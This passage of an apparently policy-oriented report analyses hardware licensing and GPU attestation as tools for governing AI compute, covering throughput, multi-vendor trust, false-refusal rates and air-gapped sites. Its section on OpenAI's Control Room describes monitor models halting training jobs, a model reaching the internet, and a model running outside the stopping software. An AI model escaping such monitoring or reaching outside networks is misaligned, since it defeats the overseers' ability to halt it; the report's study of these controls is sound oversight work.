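5. The cloud service returns a signed token with an overall pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the other details, such as the reason for a revocation.

The customer's software then decides what to do with the result, as in the passport model.

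NVIDIA says its cloud attestation service can support anything from one workstation to a data centre with thousands of GPUs without slowing down. Running it is easier than running a licensing service because, as NVIDIA explains elsewhere, attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. If the service fails, new workloads cannot be attested, but running ones continue. If workloads needed a licence that was regularly renewed, running ones would depend on the service too.

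The service also collects each GPU's unique identity and the IP address that sent the request. NVIDIA says it uses this information to run the service, keep it secure and fix faults, and deletes it when it is no longer needed. These records might help a regulator trace chips, but they cover only GPUs whose users request attestation.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that many rented GPUs give customers no access to the manufacturer's attestation. They tested a substitute that recognises a chip by small differences in its memory response times and estimates its location from network delays. It placed one rented Blackwell GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. But the method needs the owner's cooperation, since whoever controls the machine can cut the power or refuse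 to run the test.

### A failed check does not stop the chip

A GPU that fails attestation can probably still compute. NVIDIA does not say so outright, but its documentation identifies the only mechanism that could block computation and who controls it.

In confidential-computing mode, a GPU accepts no work until someone sets it to the ready state. NVIDIA states that passing attestation does not do this automatically, so the user or the data centre's management software has to. Google Cloud tells its customers to do it themselves after every reboot. A user could presumably set the GPU to ready even after it failed attestation. Outside confidential-computing mode, a GPU can still undergo attestation, but it has no ready state to withhold if attestation fails.

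NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) warns that if the ready state is switched off after attestation, the GPU's driver will not load, and the only remedy is to reset the whole virtual machine. Azure Sphere has no comparable way to stop local work. However, the GPU's user controls this setting, and NVIDIA mentions switching it off as a mistake to avoid.

The largest training runs are also unlikely to use this mode. The same guide lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data straight into and out of GPU memory, as unsupported under confidential computing. Large clusters generally rely on it for speed.

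NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using and replace any GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked. A bank protecting its customers' data would probably take that advice, but a smuggler would not. Secure boot is the only check that is enforced without anyone's cooperation, and it involves no outside service.

Current GPU attestation can therefore shut down hardware by isolating it, as Azure Sphere does. To govern computation, an outside service would need a licence check on the chip. The rest of the scaling question is what would happen if manufacturers built such a check.

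### Twelve licences a second, or 23,000

The number of messages is manageable. If each of a million chips needs one licence a day, the service has to issue

1,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 12 licences a second.

Petrie's embedded off-switch needs many more licences, because every security block requires its own. At his assumed two licences a day for each of 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Each exchange consists mainly of a 16-byte nonce and a signature, typically 64 bytes for the kind Petrie prefers, so the traffic would total less than two megabytes a second before overheads.

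Let's Encrypt's revocation service has handled more traffic than this, answering about 130,000 requests a second at its peak. The comparison makes licensing look slightly easier than it is, because a revocation service can send the same signed answer to many people, while each of Petrie's licences needs a new signature.

A restart would be harder for the service to handle than the average load. Petrie's blocks lose their allowance whenever the power goes off, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100 million licences before it could resume work. A service that could issue only 23,000 a second would take 72 minutes, even if it had no other customers to serve. The operator would have to plan capacity for large power cuts.

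The equipment that holds the signing key could also be a bottleneck. Petrie recommends keeping the authority's private keys in certified hardware security modules, hardened devices that store keys and sign messages on request. In a 2025 Microsoft presentation, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, Kelly describes the usual arrangement, in which servers reach a central cluster of these modules over an encrypted connection. He lists "scaling challenges" among its drawbacks and calls it impractical for some workloads.

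Microsoft responded by putting its own security chip into every new Azure server in 2025. The chip keeps keys close to the processor that uses them, and the central service remains behind it. This is good evidence that distance and load matter when servers use keys constantly. It is weaker evidence about licences, because a server may need a key thousands of times a second, while a chip needs permission only once or twice a day. Kelly also gives no measurements of the delay the new chips avoid.

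A regulator who wanted to approve every job separately would face a problem more like Microsoft's, but would find Microsoft's solution harder to copy. Microsoft owns the servers that contain its chips, while a regulator's equivalent hardware would sit in the operator's building, where a hostile operator could attack it.

### Many parts from several manufacturers

Petrie's security blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, so the authority can issue a simple licence without evidence about the rest of the server. But to check what a chip is doing before renewing its licence, the authority must also trust the equipment that sends the chip its work and reports the results.

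On Azure Sphere, that equipment is mostly one microcontroller running Microsoft's operating system, whereas an AI server contains many separate computers. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for confidential-computing systems, assigns responsibility for the evidence to several organisations. The table combines the checklist's entries with information from NVIDIA's documents on individual parts.

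| Part | What it does | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Performs the AI computation | NVIDIA and the server maker |
| Switches between GPUs | Carry data from one GPU to another | NVIDIA |
| Host processor | Runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs | The server maker, using Intel's or AMD's security features |
| Network processor | Connects the server to other servers | NVIDIA, for its BlueField-3 model |
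| Motherboard, startup firmware and management controller | Start the server and let staff manage it remotely | The server maker |

Several of these parts have their own identities. BlueField-3 has a certificate chain with separate fingerprints for its startup and running firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists certificates for switch trays.

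NVIDIA has begun to check some parts together. On servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, one protected mode covers all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and attestation measures both kinds of chip. NVIDIA removed the encryption between GPUs in this mode to improve performance.

The host processor is the most difficult part, because trust in the GPU depends on it. Intel explains that the protected area on the host processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that flows between the two. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor could therefore undermine a report about an NVIDIA chip.

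Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want to end accelerators' dependence on the host processor. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories from the most capable states, would require accelerators to authenticate one another without the host and to encrypt the data that passes between them. They note that Blackwell still depends on the host to isolate its memory and verify code. Chips that met the draft's requirements would leave a licensing authority with fewer parts to check.

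A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 12,500 servers and 50,000 internal switches. With at least one host processor, network processor and management controller in each server, a single authority would have to keep track of about 187,500 parts in total. Each manufacturer updates its firmware on its own schedule, and after each update the authority needs new reference measurements, or it will flag the updated firmware as tampered with.

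### When one refusal stops thousands of chips

The chips training a large model divide up each step of the calculation, exchange their results and then begin the next step together. If one chip stops, the others have to wait or go back to the last saved copy of the job.

Suppose a job uses *N* chips and each has a probability *p* of being wrongly refused on a given day. The expected number of interruptions a day is *Np*. With 100,000 chips and a one-in-a-million error,

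100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1,

or about one interruption every ten days. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the error rate of a licensing service for accelerators.

An interruption every ten days would be tolerable. If the operator saved the job every hour, each interruption would lose half an hour of work on average, which is 50,000 chip-hours but only about 0.2% of the cluster's time. Operators already save their jobs regularly and keep spare chips to deal with ordinary hardware failures. An error rate of one in 10,000 would cause ten interruptions a day and waste about a fifth of the cluster's time.

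The error rate has to be far lower if every chip contains many independent locks. In Petrie's design, one block that wrongly stopped working could make the whole chip's results faulty. The table shows how often this would interrupt a job on 100,000 chips.

| Daily chance that one lock wrongly stops | One lock per chip | 1,000 locks per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Once a day | 1,000 times a day |
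| 1 in a million | Every 10 days | 100 times a day |
| 1 in a billion | Every 27 years | Every 10 days |

A hundred interruptions a day is one every 14 minutes, and a job that saved its progress hourly would hardly advance. The large number of locks in embedded off-switches makes them hard to attack but also creates more chances for error. Each lock therefore needs a failure rate about a thousand times lower than that of a single firmware check.

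Early renewal protects chips against a lost message, so the dangerous errors are those that last until a chip's permission expires, such as the authority's records wrongly listing the chip as stolen.

Requiring evidence about the whole server would create more opportunities for error. If all 187,500 parts in the earlier example had the same one-in-a-million daily error rate, and any one could block a renewal, the job would stop about every five days instead of every ten.

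The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and many would not be. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists innocent reasons for a failed check, including a lost connection, a missing reference file and a driver fault, and its general guidance adds expired certificates. A missing reference file, for example, would affect every GPU with that driver version. An operator can replace one refused chip with a spare, but does not have enough spares to replace an entire cluster.

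Customers can also lose access to the service for administrative reasons. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would require a digital key, which customers obtain through an NVIDIA account. A customer whose account was closed by mistake would presumably be unable to attest any of its GPUs. This would delay new work under today's startup checks, and would eventually stop existing work as well if licences were compulsory.

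### Sites with no outside connection

Some of the most important data centres may have no connection to a licensing service. The SL5 draft, from a non-profit task force, calls for a network with no external connections. The task force wants AI laboratories to be able to reach this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

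The most tightly controlled part of an SL5 site is the weight enclave, which contains the systems with direct access to a protected model. Only approved and signed software may run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop anyone from copying the model out, even if other defences fail.

The draft would make licensing easier in one respect, because it requires every accelerator in a weight enclave to have a hardware-based identity and support remote attestation. It builds on the US government's catalogue of security controls, which allows organisations to limit device authentication to certain devices because it is difficult at scale. Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless apply it to all of these accelerators. They also warn that hardware security features take years to develop, so laboratories need to approach chipmakers early.

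Customers can already check attestation inside such a site to some extent. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which customers run on their own premises and which stores copies of the reference measurements and certificate statuses. NVIDIA offers it by agreement for very large or air-gapped sites. Intel's local verifier for GPUs is less independent because it still gets the measurements and statuses from NVIDIA.

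Stored certificate statuses go out of date between refreshes, as any downloaded revocation list does. Operating licences expire without needing a message, but somebody still has to bring new ones into the site.

Staff could carry the licences in on a storage device, as several of the licensing proposals suggest. Under the SL5 draft, data from outside would first have to wait in a separate area for screening. Outgoing data might cause more concern. If 100,000 chips each had 1,000 blocks, and each block made two requests a day, the nonces alone would come to 3.2 gigabytes a day. Because nonces are random numbers, a guard could not easily distinguish them from encrypted secrets. One request a day from each chip would produce only 1.6 megabytes of nonces, which would fit much more easily within a strict limit on outgoing data.

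Laboratories have begun to isolate at least part of their work from the internet. OpenAI trains its models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An outside licensing service would have to work across that barrier without weakening it.

### How OpenAI stops its own jobs

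A willing operator can stop a job much faster than any of the proposed licences could. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The system responsible is called Control Room. It covers every research job that asks a model for output, including jobs that train or evaluate models, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), gives the sequence:

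1. A monitoring model reviews the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

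The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that means the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. A cached permission works like a very short-lived licence. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay further and eventually make the stop immediate.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. This already applies to all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, so at least one leading laboratory has accepted that a fault in a central service may halt its most valuable research. But OpenAI controls both the service and the machines, and can repair a fault without waiting for a regulator. Its willingness to rely on its own service is therefore weak evidence that it would rely on someone else's.

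A daily licence would take 12 hours on average to stop a chip, more than 1,000 times as long as Control Room's maximum delay. Control Room is also more precise, because it stops one job and leaves others running on the same hardware. It is the better tool for a laboratory alarmed by its own model. But it depends on software that OpenAI controls, so it offers no protection if OpenAI refuses a government's order or someone steals the chips. It also could not stop a model that managed to run outside that software.

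### What a fleet trial would have to measure

A trial on a working cluster could replace the invented error rate with a measured one, but it would need to be large. If the organisers saw no wrongful refusals in *n* chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day), they could be 95% confident that the true daily rate was below about 3/*n*. To show that it was below one in a million, they would need three million chip-days without a wrongful refusal, which is 10,000 chips for 300 days or 100,000 chips for a month.

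The organisers should record the cause of each failure and how many chips it affected. A few spare chips would be enough to handle ten refusals spread over a year, but ten thousand in one afternoon would require a different service. The organisers should also count the chip-hours lost, including the time the rest of the job spent waiting, because the number of refused chips alone would understate the loss.

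Failures that affect many machines at once may be too rare to occur during the trial, so the organisers would have to cause some. They could disconnect the service, withhold a reference file after a driver update, or restart a whole building at once, then measure how long the cluster takes to resume work. Each test should include servers with parts from different manufacturers. At least one site should have no outside connection, to test whether staff can deliver licences by hand on time.

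The trial would also have to show that refusing to renew a chip's licence stops the chip. The organisers could refuse renewal for a random sample of chips and record when each one stopped. The slowest chips, and any that never stopped, would matter more than the average stopping time.

Most of these tests need accelerators with a working licence check, which nobody has built yet. But an operator could start measuring false alarms now by running NVIDIA's existing attestation daily on an ordinary cluster and logging the failures without acting on them.
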